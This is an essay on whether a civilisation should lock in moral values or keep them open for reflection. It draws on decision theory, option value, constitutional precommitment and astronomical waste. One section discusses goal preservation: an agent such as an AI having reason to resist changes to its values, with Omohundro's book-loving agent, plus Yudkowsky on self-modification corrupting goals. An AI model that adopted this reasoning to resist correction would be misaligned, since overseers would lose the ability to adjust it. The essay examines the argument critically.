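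Moral errors would matter more if people settled space. If they had done so a few hundred years ago, *For A Deep Reflection* suggests, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation with them, and today they might take factory farming. A less visible mistake would be to choose the wrong theory of value. *Totalism* measures a population's value by adding up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* views count only the part of each person's welfare above a threshold as a gain, and subtract any shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a trillion people with a welfare of 0.5 each. A totalist counts this as a gain of half a trillion units, and a critical-level theorist counts it as a loss of the same size.

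Keeping options open does not by itself correct wrongs already under way. Williams thinks a catastrophe is probably happening now, so he wants society to look for it urgently and accept sacrifices on the scale of those made in a war. He suggests considering more austere lives, to free money for science and education, and less privacy, to give researchers better data. He rejects the apparently cautious policy of doing as little as possible, because a society that followed it would neglect its duties to help others and would learn nothing. His argument therefore supports preserving the ability to change course, but not a leisurely pause. He also admits that later people might have to reverse some of his own emergency measures.

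### The value of learning before acting

Decision theorists have a precise account of when it is worth learning more before acting. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Jonny, who can rent a stall on a beach for $10. If the weather is sunny, he will sell fifty ice creams at a profit of $1 each before rent, and if it rains he will sell none. At even odds, renting is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would rent only for a sunny day and average 0.5 × $40 = $20, so the forecast is worth $5. It would be worth nothing if he were going to rent the stall anyway, because its value comes only from the chance that it changes what he does.

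The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent must choose an act *a* without knowing which hypothesis *h* is true, and *u*(*a*, *h*) is the utility of each act under each hypothesis. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

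max over *a* of Σ *P*(*h*) *u*(*a*, *h*), summing over *h*.

She could instead make a free observation with possible results *e* and then choose. Her expectation is now

Σ *P*(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ *P*(*h* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*)], summing over *e* outside the brackets and over *h* inside them.

This second quantity is never smaller than the first. An agent who observes before acting could ignore the result and pick the act she would have picked anyway, which would give her the first quantity. Choosing the best act for each result can only match or improve on that. She gains unless one act would be best whatever she observed.

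Good's agent loses nothing by observing first and can still choose any act afterwards. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered acts that remove later choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. If planners kept the forests, they could still build the road later.

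Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model with two periods. In the first, a planner builds or preserves. By the second, she has learned what each option is worth, but she can choose only if she preserved. Suppose that in the second period a road will be worth 6, while the forest will be worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. A planner who works with averages compares 6 with 5 and sees no reason to spare the forest. But a planner who expects to learn the forest's worth will keep it if it is worth 10 and build if it is worth 0, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The difference of 2 is the *option value* of preserving. In general it is

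*E*[max(*B*keep, *B*build)] − max(*E*[*B*keep], *E*[*B*build]),

where *B*keep and *B*build are the second-period benefits of the two options and *E* is the average over what the planner might learn. It is never negative, and it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

A positive option value does not always justify waiting, however. If building the road early brought extra first-period benefits worth 3, the planner should build at once and give up the option worth 2. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) similarly distinguishes the value of learning, given that one preserves, from the net value of preserving. Option value also disappears if nobody learns anything by waiting. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity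 to learn as its conditions. A society that forbade moral debate would meet only the first two, however long it postponed its decision.

### When the thing learned is moral

Good's proof does not require the hypotheses to be empirical. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same method to moral information, which they take to include any argument, experience or intuition that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim.

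They imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria prevention, which buys 100,000 years of healthy human life, or a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, but if she is wrong, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy years. Its expected value is 38,000 years, so on her current beliefs she should fund malaria prevention. But because there is a small chance that this is a large mistake, she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth for certain. If philosophical argument favours the right answer 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even an argument in favour of the hens would leave her too doubtful to change the grant. The moral probabilities are invented, but the example shows that the value of reflection can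 depend heavily on how reliable it is.

Reflection may also become less reliable the longer it goes on. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that each step of an argument may contain an error, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions against the world are likely to go wrong. Small chances of error add up, as with Williams's fifteen judgements. The reader concluded that people should reflect while they expand into space and learn from what they try. This would test their conclusions, but some of the experiments might be impossible to undo.

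The foundation example also assumes that a year of healthy life is worth the same on both moral views, but rival theories do not always share a scale. According to ordinary morality, killing is far worse than letting die. Someone who rejects the distinction might think that letting die is as bad as killing seems to be, or that killing is only as bad as letting die seems to be. *Moral Uncertainty* shows that the first version can dominate a decision even if it is improbable, while the second hardly matters. A society that wants to calculate the value of moral knowledge has to settle such comparisons first, which are themselves controversial.

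A deeper difficulty is that Good's agent is one person whose utilities stay the same as her beliefs change. When a society waits, other people make the later choice, and their freedom to choose is valuable to the earlier generation only if they share its aim. Someone who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, can treat wiser successors as better informed versions of herself. Someone who cares about liberty for its own sake cannot do this, because if her successors conclude that liberty doesn't matter, they have not found a better way to get what she wanted.

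The possibility that later people will see things differently is, by itself, a weak reason to wait. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, modelled a society using up a fixed stock of a resource, such as oil, while unsure how much later generations would want it. Suppose their desire for it will become 20% stronger or 20% weaker, with equal probability. If people care only about consuming the resource, this uncertainty gives the present generation no reason to save more. Once tastes have changed, every remaining barrel is worth more or less in the same proportion, so the change does not affect how fast people should use the rest. The present generation has a reason to conserve more only if it expects tastes to strengthen on average. The results are more complicated for something like a forest, which people also value for its existence.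 But the model suggests that an advocate of moral delay has to show that later views will probably be better, or at least that they will reveal something that changes what the present generation should have done.

### Whether later people would act on what they learned

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord state that their formula assumes a perfectly rational agent who acts on her own judgement of what is best. If Jonny knows that he is too lazy to rent the stall, even a perfect forecast is worthless to him. Societies can also be too lazy or unwilling to act on what they learn.

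Forethought's essay is pessimistic about whether people will want to follow the results of moral reflection, even if advanced AI lets them reflect far more than they do now. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. People might similarly ask for moral advice that takes their religion or their nation's interests as given. A person buying a birthday present might suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, but buy it anyway. The essay suggests that most people today would dismiss open-ended reflection on the good as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves unpleasantly alien.

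Explaining the reasons might not help much. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought could fail to persuade them in an afternoon, much as a Sumerian priest would have struggled to see why online privacy matters. If moral belief does motivate action, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truths and do nothing. Great wealth might leave more to spend on moral aims, but billionaires now give away only about 6% of what their fortunes plausibly earn. The essay is more hopeful that a minority who did care could bargain with everyone else for much of what they wanted. These problems reduce what an advocate of waiting can expect to gain, but they don't show that later people would use their freedom worse than we would use ours, since we have the same weaknesses.

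### A worked model

A small model shows how these considerations interact. A society has to decide whether to fix a moral view, *A*, or wait. Let a future that follows the correct view be worth 1. The society has confidence *p* that *A* is correct, and a future governed by *A* is worth *b* if *A* is wrong. Fixing *A* is then worth

*V*(fix) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If the society waits, there is a chance *k* that its values drift or that somebody captures the process, which leaves a future worth *c*. Otherwise it has a chance *q* of finding the right view and acting on it. If it fails to, it goes back to fixing *A*. Delay costs a fraction *d* of whatever value results. Waiting is therefore worth

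*V*(wait) = (1 − *d*)[(1 − *k*)(*q* + (1 − *q*) × *V*(fix)) + *kc*].

If *b* and *c* are 0.1, *q* is 0.5, *d* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.6, fixing *A* is worth 0.64. Waiting with no risk of drift or capture is worth 0.99 × 0.82, or about 0.81. Each percentage point of *k* lowers this by about 0.007, so waiting is better unless *k* exceeds about 24%. If *p* is 0.9 instead, fixing *A* is worth 0.91 and waiting without that risk is worth about 0.945, so waiting is better only if *k* is below about 4%. The threshold falls because a more confident society gains less from reflection and loses more if reflection goes wrong.

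The tolerable risk also depends heavily on *q*:

| Largest *k* at which waiting wins | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6 | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| *p* = 0.9 | Waiting never wins | 4% | 8% |

In the bottom left cell, the small loss from delay cancels the gain from reflection even if nothing else goes wrong. Nobody has a good way to measure *q*. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests starting from how often past study has changed a person's views and how much difference the changes made. It also reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may be signs of overconfidence instead of progress.

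Higher stakes do not automatically favour waiting. Suppose a wrong *A* and a captured reflection would both lead to a dystopia worth −1. With *q* back at 0.5, the thresholds barely move, from 24% to 25% and from 4% to 5%, because either choice can now end in dystopia. Waiting looks better if mistaken values are much worse than captured ones, and worse if captured values are much worse than mistaken ones. If *b* is 0.8, so that even the wrong view produces a fairly good future, a society with *p* = 0.6 should tolerate a *k* of less than 4%.

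Risk also builds up over time. If the chance of drift or capture were 1% per century and the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would be worth the risk for a little over four centuries in the society with *p* = 0.9 and for about twenty-seven in the society with *p* = 0.6. The 10,000-year wait MacAskill once imagined would be too risky for both.

The model leaves out several things that might change the answer. It assumes *A* is safe once fixed, but whoever enforces *A* could also drift from it or abuse their position. If fixing *A* carried the same risk as waiting, that risk would mostly cancel, so *k* should measure only the extra danger of waiting. The model also omits the possibility that careful people could abandon *A* in good faith even though it was right. Finally, it includes only two choices, but the convention could entrench *A* for thirty years and then reconsider it.

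### When the option is worth least

The model also treats *k* and *q* as single, independent numbers, but the societies most likely to create terrible futures may be the ones least likely to reflect well. Writers concerned with preventing suffering have made this point against a related argument about extinction. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because later people could learn more and still choose extinction, which cannot be undone. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people in a dystopia would probably lack the will or the coordination to end it, since a world whose people had both would be unlikely to be so bad.

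The post collects earlier statements of the point. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm in the future comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Lukas Gloor adds that if we leave moral questions to later generations, people will prevent suffering only where careful altruists are already in charge, which is where it is least necessary to do so.

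Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, and careful people control eighty of them while cruel or indifferent people control the other twenty. Five of the eighty and all of the twenty would be terrible if they continued. If only the careful people would use an option to stop, it would be used in at most five of the twenty-five terrible futures.

Gloor thinks some option value remains despite this, because even careful altruists would have some suffering left to prevent and might discover considerations that nobody has yet thought of. He accepts that option value makes preventing extinction notably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. One commenter on the post was more sceptical, saying it would be little comfort if machines that would fill the universe with paperclips first reflected at length on what colour the paperclips should be. The commenter argued that reflective people might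 still choose futures with harsh retribution or accept terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness.

Another commenter complained that the post's title was too broad, since the argument is about extinction, not every attempt to keep options open. The distinction matters for lock-in because preventing extinction keeps somebody in a position to choose but does little to determine who. Some proposals for reflection, including MacAskill's viatopia, try to improve the people and institutions that will choose, and they answer the objection only as far as they succeed. Just declining to fix any values would leave the choice to whoever holds power later.

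The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes now instead of relying on later people to avoid them. For a convention, that might mean entrenching a narrow ban on extreme cruelty while leaving most moral questions open. Such a ban would matter most under rulers who did not care about its purpose, so the delegates would have to make it hard to repeal and hard to ignore.

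## The case for fixing values believed correct

A delegate who wants to make the ownership rule permanent can accept that past societies made terrible moral mistakes and that her own is probably making some. She might still think that a few convictions are too secure to reopen, or that people who care about something should stop that care from fading. She might expect a rival to fix values if the convention does not, or doubt that there is any hidden moral truth for later people to find. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

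### Convictions firmer than the arguments against them

Suppose a delegate presents an argument that slavery is sometimes permissible. Its premises look plausible, and nobody can find a gap in the reasoning. If the other delegates are surer that slavery is wrong than that all the premises are true, they should conclude that some premise is false, even if they cannot say which. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world the same way. He was more certain that he knew the thing in front of him was a pencil than that the sceptics' assumptions were all true.

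This justifies the delegates in keeping their belief. To justify binding later people to it, they also have to show that anyone who gave it up would probably be making a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the rule is right, *m* the chance that later people would repeal it if it is right, and *r* the chance that they would repeal it if it is wrong. If losing a good rule is as bad as being stuck with a bad one, making the rule permanent is better when

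*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Suppose later people would repeal a bad rule 90% of the time and a good one only 1% of the time. If the delegates are 99.9% sure of the rule, the chance of a mistaken repeal is about 1% and that of a justified one is 0.09%. About eleven in every twelve repeals would be mistakes, so the delegates should make the rule permanent. At 95%, the confidence Williams assumed for each of his fifteen judgements, more than four in five repeals would correct an error. The break-even point is about 98.9%, so on these numbers the delegates should fix a handful of near-certain convictions and leave everything else open.

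Critics can reply that people in the past felt just as sure of views that now seem monstrous. The delegate can answer that a slaveholder had reasons to distrust his certainty, because it served his interests and he had reached it without listening to the people he enslaved. Her belief that slavery is wrong has neither fault. This is a good answer about slavery, but somebody would have to check whether her other convictions pass the same test, which would itself be moral inquiry.

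Another reply is that people may be right about a value but word it badly. The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution abolished slavery in 1865 but made an exception for the punishment of convicted criminals. Southern states later leased convicts to private employers. The amendment's drafters were right about slavery, but an unchangeable version would have preserved the exception along with the ban.

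In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) makes a related complaint about bills of rights. Drafters may choose wording that avoids the disagreements of their time, and later courts argue about the wording instead of the moral question. If a bill protects property but not welfare, judges may also give property more weight than if it listed both. Fixing only the values people are surest of could likewise distort how they weigh the values left open.

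### Protecting what one cares about

An agent that cares about something usually has a reason to keep caring about it. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would stop collecting books and start destroying them. That would be a disaster by the agent's original values, so it should go to great lengths to prevent the change.

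The reasoning is simple to state exactly. Let *U* measure what the agent cares about now and *V* what it would care about after the change. Let *a* be the act with the highest expected *U*, and *b* the act with the highest expected *V*. Then

*E*[*U*(*a*)] ≥ *E*[*U*(*b*)],

because no act has a higher expected *U* than *a*. By its present standard, the agent can only lose or break even if its later self acts on a different one, unless the change brings some other benefit.

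I. J. Good's proof supports learning because his agent's standard stays the same, whereas the book lover's standard changes. People should therefore welcome a long reflection if they expect it to inform their values, but be wary if they expect it to replace them.

Tomasik points out that people already try to preserve their goals, for example through marriage vows and corporate bylaws. Their institutions have drifted anyway, partly because people cannot copy themselves exactly or return their brains to an earlier state. Digital minds might find preservation easier, but he leans towards thinking that it would still be hard. A future civilisation may be a society of many interacting agents, with no single set of goals to write down and protect. Digital minds are also easier to edit than human brains, so without vigorous safeguards their values might drift faster than ours.

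Another difficulty is that self-improvement could corrupt an AI's goals. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times, without proving each change correct, is bound to go wrong eventually. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, a billion changes would produce a thousand corruptions on average. Such proofs seem extremely difficult for AI systems built from learned, often uninterpretable networks.

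Tomasik expects that even if some civilisation does preserve its goals, values will have drifted so much by then that those goals might look almost completely alien to us. He imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue forever. Someone today who expects moral concern to keep widening may be making the same mistake. A defender of fixing values could take this as a reason to act soon, before values drift that far. But her safeguards would likely fail because of the same obstacles that make drift likely.

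Omohundro's argument also has an exception, because Tomasik's definition of goal preservation allows changes that an agent approves of under its current goals. Someone who wants to treat people justly, and suspects that she does not fully understand justice, already approves of being corrected, so preserving that goal requires her to stay open to argument. A defender of fixing values can reply that people also care about particular things. A parent loves her own child even if someone else deserves love more, and she would not regard losing that love as a correction.

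People can also use the goal-preservation argument whatever their values are. A slaveholder who fears that his grandchildren will free his slaves has the same kind of reason to lock in his values as an abolitionist has to lock in hers. The argument explains why a group would want to make its values permanent, but it gives nobody else a reason to let the group do so.

### If someone will fix values anyway

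A delegate who would prefer to leave morality open may still think this is not a real option. If some group will eventually make its values permanent, a group that declines to do so leaves the decision to its rivals. Tomasik compares a civilisation whose goals drift to a golf ball that rolls around until it falls into a hole and stays there. He adds that the ball might never fall in, or something might knock it out again.

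Suppose two groups could each try to fix their values, and our group scores the results by its own values. An open future is worth 0.8, a future with our values fixed is worth 0.6, and one with the rival's values fixed is worth 0.2. If both groups try, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival refrains | Rival tries |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| We try | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Our group should refrain if it expects the rival to refrain, and try if it thinks the rival more likely than not to try. The rival may reason the same way, so both could try only because each fears the other will. Each would then get 0.4 on average, half of the 0.8 each would get if both refrained. The contest itself might also do great damage, which the table doesn't include.

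Acting on the argument can thus bring about the danger it is meant to prevent, because a group that prepares to fix its values gives others a reason to hurry or to unite against it. Tomasik notes that countries may band together when one power looks likely to dominate the rest. The groups would do better to assure each other that neither will try to fix its values, if they can. The argument is strongest when no such assurance is possible and the rival's values are terrible. If a future under the rival were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, our group should try only if it thought the rival at least 80% likely to try.

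A group that declines to fix values for everyone does not necessarily give up all influence. Tomasik discusses a suggestion, which Paul Christiano made without much confidence, that a group might keep its share of the world's wealth indefinitely because machines would do most of the work and would share their owners' values more fully than employees or children do. Tomasik objects that some investments do better than others, wars destroy wealth unevenly, and coalitions take it from one another. Even if a group's share stayed the same on average across possible outcomes, its actual share could fall to almost nothing.

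### When there may be no hidden answer

Moral realists can see reflection as a search for moral truths that exist whether or not anyone finds them. Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, argues that deferring to such a search could simply be a loss for some people.

An anti-realist can still be uncertain about her idealised values. According to Gloor, there might be a fact about what she would conclude after open-minded reflection, which she could in principle discover, or there might be no such fact, because the result would depend on how she set the reflection up. If she could go through a reflection procedure ten times from the same starting point, and ended with her present view four times and three other views twice each, her values would be *under-defined*, meaning that nothing about her beliefs and psychology picks out one set as hers.

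Gloor compares possible moral views to mountains behind fog. If the fog cleared to show a single unmistakable mountain, moral realism would be true. If it showed several, each would be a coherent moral view, and it would make no sense to ask which was correct. A traveller with no attachment to any mountain loses nothing by continuing to look around, but one who has already chosen a mountain would have to give it up to return to an open-minded search. Gloor also uses the example of "athletic fitness", which can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. A marathon runner who understands this has no reason to pause training until experts agree on one meaning.

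Gloor argues that people with settled convictions can lose something by deferring to reflection. Even if reflection would find any answer that different procedures converge on, the procedures might not converge, and the results would then not all be equally good to these people. Convergence would be attractive because it would lead people to the principles that seem most worth living by after their best thinking, and someone with settled convictions already has such principles. Losing them to the somewhat arbitrary result of an unfamiliar procedure would matter to her in the same way as missing the truth would matter to a realist. The more confident she is, the less she can expect to gain from deferring to reflection and the more she risks.

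Gloor also doubts that reflection would spare people the need to choose. More time, information and advice might never make one answer stand out, and at some point they would have to commit to certain principles. They can postpone that choice to a later stage of reflection, but doing so already commits them to trusting the procedure over their present convictions.

Gloor still doesn't recommend closing the question for good. He thinks open-minded reflection is clearly right for people who have a poor grasp of the options. He also accepts that some uncertainty about the options always remains, and that those that look separate may turn out to be parts of one larger view. He advises most people to avoid both extremes. They can protect the convictions they are sure of and use reflection to work out what those convictions leave unsettled, while watching for ways reflection can go wrong.

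Gloor's argument also concerns a person's own values. He says that having a moral conviction does not entitle an anti-realist to "play dirty" against people with different ones. Someone who refuses to hand her values over to a procedure is making a decision about herself, whereas a convention that locks values in is deciding for everyone who comes later, so it needs a further reason to think it may bind them.

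### Binding a later self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, János Kis (2009) gives two reasons why this arrangement is compatible with Ulysses's freedom. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and expects to be irrational when he tries to cancel it. He also gives his crew exact instructions, so they carry out his will without substituting their own judgement. If they had untied him when he begged and he had survived, he would have regretted being released.

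It can be hard for other people to tell when someone is lucid. In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is easy to answer with the sirens, because everyone knows in advance what their song does. It is harder when a person simply changes his mind. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the political theorist Jon Elster lists preference change alongside passion as something people may want to protect themselves against.

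Derek Parfit gives an example of such a change in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he loses them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

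Parfit distinguishes the Russian's case from that of Ulysses. We ordinarily think that a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. Ulysses's pleas do not count as a release because temptation clouds his judgement, but the Russian's judgement is clear. The Russian's wife might still feel bound, because she might regard the young man she made the promise to as a different self from the husband now asking. Parfit thinks this makes more sense if a person's identity over time consists of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. A life would then be somewhat like the history of a nation, which we can divide into periods if the nation changes enough.

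In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that Parfit applies this idea selectively. On Parfit's account, a promise cannot bind a later self who did not make it, but the young Russian commits his later self by giving away land that self will inherit. The wife has presumably also changed over twenty years and may no longer be the self who promised. If her husband's change resembles a death, she might even be his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. Beck also notes that the husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, so he might keep some right to release her from her promise.

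Parfit could answer that the promise binds only the wife, while the document gives away the land. That still would not explain why the young man may give away property that the older man will inherit.

Sympathy for the young man may also come partly from his cause. Suppose instead that he is a reactionary who fears becoming a liberal. He signs a document that will keep the land from the peasants, and his wife promises never to revoke it. The two promises have the same structure, but many people who admire the first wife for keeping her word would want the second to break hers. If so, their judgement depends heavily on what happens to the peasants, and the example gives little independent support to the idea that an earlier self should prevail over a later one.

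### From one person to successive generations

Later generations are different people from those who would fix their values, whatever the truth about personal identity. Parfit observes that most of us think our children are not bound by our commitments, and he uses this to make it more plausible that our later selves are not bound either. If the comparison between selves and generations holds, it counts against fixing values for later people at least as much as it counts in favour.

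Many writers have nevertheless described constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. In his chapter on constitutions, Elster quotes Spinoza's observation that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even those kings could not repeal established laws. Elster helped popularize the comparison with Ulysses but later withdrew much of his support for it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay, he credits the change largely to his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, who had objected that political actors want to restrain other people and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. He adds that it can be very misleading to apply concepts from the study of individuals to groups, as if groups were large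 individuals.

Waldron takes the objection further. Ulysses's ropes protect him from a temporary lapse in judgment, but a constitution also restrains people who have thought carefully and reached a different view of what a right requires. When people reasonably disagree about a right, he argues, it is unclear why an earlier understanding should prevail over a later one. Suppose 60% of the founding convention favours one definition of "person" and 40% favours another, and a generation later the proportions are reversed. There is no reason to treat the first majority's view as society's true judgment and the second's as a lapse. If the first majority entrenches its definition and calls this precommitment, it is extending its victory to votes it would otherwise lose.

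Kis reports that Waldron also thinks panics and passing temptations do not justify permanent restraints, because a rule that delays decisions would give people time to calm down.

*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*, explains why he would reject the reply that power should go to whichever generation is more likely to be right. People who disagree about rights also disagree about how to reason about them, and so about who reasons best. They cannot use the right answer to choose a procedure whose purpose is to settle what the right answer is. Waldron's argument is compatible with there being moral truths. He says only that moralists share no method for identifying them that compares with the methods of science.

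Kis tries to defend precommitment without assuming that one side is irrational. He argues that even clear-headed people who disagree need a way to make common decisions, and some procedures are more likely than others to produce good ones. They therefore have a reason to commit themselves to a better procedure and make it hard to change. He adds that Waldron's objections would count against representative government, which Waldron supports, because members of parliament also exercise independent judgement and may vote against what most citizens want.

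Kis builds on Stephen Holmes (1988), who asked in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. In Kis's summary, Holmes answers that individuals cannot act together until they settle on a way of deciding. This is a good reason to entrench rules about voting and debate, but a much weaker reason for a convention to settle a first-order question, because later people could still govern themselves if they were free to reopen it.

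The comparison with Ulysses works across generations when the founders can foresee a particular temptation. Imagine a convention that meets just before people learn to create digital workers who can suffer. Its members don't yet gain anything from mistreating such workers, but their grandchildren may own millions of them. The founders can therefore claim to be better placed to judge this one issue without claiming to be wiser overall. They would have a good case for a firm rule against cruelty to these workers. But Ulysses's crew untied him once the ship had passed the island, and to justify a permanent rule, the founders would have to believe that the temptation would never end.

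### The people of 1700

Few people today wish that a devout Protestant in 1700 had been able to fix his values, but as a delegate to a convention that year, he could have used all the same reasoning. He would have been certain that blasphemy deserved punishment. Three years earlier, the Scottish authorities had hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for it. Tomasik remarks that medieval peasants might have been horrified by modern irreligion, gender equality and tolerance, and the delegate would probably have shared much of that horror. He would also have had good reason to fear rivals, since Louis XIV had outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685. And if there was no hidden moral answer, he would have been right to think that his descendants might lose the things he cared about most through open-ended reflection.

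A defender can object that this test is biased. People today judge 1700 by values they hold only because nobody fixed the older ones, and if the convention had succeeded, later generations would have been equally pleased with its values. An anti-realist defender can go further and say that the delegate had reason to fix his values and that we have reason to be glad he could not, since reasons depend on what each person cares about. This position is consistent, but it means she can give the people she binds no reason to accept her decision unless they already share her values.

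A realist defender needs to show that her convictions are more reliable than those of the delegate of 1700. With the numbers used earlier, a conviction had to be at least 98.9% likely to be right before it was worth making permanent. If one in fifty of the convictions people held most firmly in 1700 was wrong, and ours are no more reliable, then ours are only 98% likely to be right, which is too low. She can argue that ours are more reliable because they have survived criticism from a much wider range of people, including descendants of those whom earlier societies silenced. That is a real difference, though the delegate could have cited many centuries of Christian agreement in support of his own convictions.

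Her best answer is to fix very little. People in 1700 also believed that it was wrong to torture someone for fun, and we would have lost nothing if they had made that belief a permanent minimum that later people were free to extend. But English crowds at the time enjoyed watching dogs attack tethered bulls, which Parliament did not ban until 1835. If people in 1700 had permanently fixed their whole understanding of cruelty, the bulls would never have been protected.

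The case for a short list of minimum protections therefore still holds if we imagine a convention writing one in 1700. That list, however, would probably have left out a ban on slavery, which a modern delegate most wants to make permanent. A few Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery in 1688, but England's slave trade was growing and most English people accepted it. The modern delegate's own list may have gaps that are just as serious.

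## What delay costs

A convention that distrusts its own list of values could wait and write a better one, but waiting would sacrifice some value. In the worked model, delay reduced the resulting value by a flat 1%. That figure was a placeholder that combined four different kinds of loss. Stars burn out and galaxies drift away before anyone uses them. People alive now die without benefits that faster progress might have brought them. Existing harms continue, including the suffering of animals. And a catastrophe may strike before the wait is over. Someone who cares about the whole future will find the loss of stars trivial and the risk of catastrophe decisive, while someone who cares mainly about people alive now may object to a delay of even ten years.

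### Resources that slip out of reach

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might use each star to power 10^42 computer operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10^17. If simulated people can have lives worth living, the supercluster could support

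10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

of them at once. At about a century per life, each century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure that doesn't rely on simulation. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, a second's delay would still forgo more than ten trillion lives.

These figures assume that the extra lives would be worth living. Bostrom also assumes that a good life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many others exist. He thinks his conclusion would still hold if both of these assumptions were relaxed somewhat.

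Bostrom concludes that people should put safety before speed, because even an enormous number of lives lost to delay can be a tiny share of those that remain possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. So by his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

How much delay matters therefore depends on the fraction of humanity's potential that is lost each year. As the universe expands, galaxies pass permanently out of reach, and in *The Precipice* Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Christiano reached a similar answer in 2013 by a rougher route, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Astronomical waste*. He argued that because the universe is roughly ten billion years old, we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than one part in ten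 billion of its value in a year, and astronomical observations seem to fit that estimate. In discussing his own proposal for deliberation in 2021, Christiano used a higher round figure of one part in a billion per year.

| Yearly loss | Cost of waiting 10,000 years | Cost of waiting a million years | Delay that a gain of one percentage point repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion (Christiano, 2013) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 million years |
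| 1 in 5 billion (Ord) | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 50 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion (Christiano, 2021) | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10 million years |

On any of these figures, the loss of cosmic resources is a poor reason to cut reflection short. But the figures assume that value counts equally whenever it arises. Ord defends this assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He measures the future by the area under a curve showing how much value exists at each moment, and does not discount later value. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since later people will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar, but Ord argues that these reasons do not apply to wellbeing. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits when the benefits go to others. A society that discounted value by just 0.1% a year would see a long reflection as a huge loss,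 because a future that began 10,000 years late would keep less than 0.005% of its value.

### Benefits for people alive now

Most of the people counted in Bostrom's calculation do not exist yet. On a *person-affecting* view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create more happy people harms nobody. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view weakens the case for patience. If nobody alive at the time would live to enjoy a settled universe, extinction would deprive six billion people of about forty years of life each, on average. He considered this loss comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, and so very important but not overriding.

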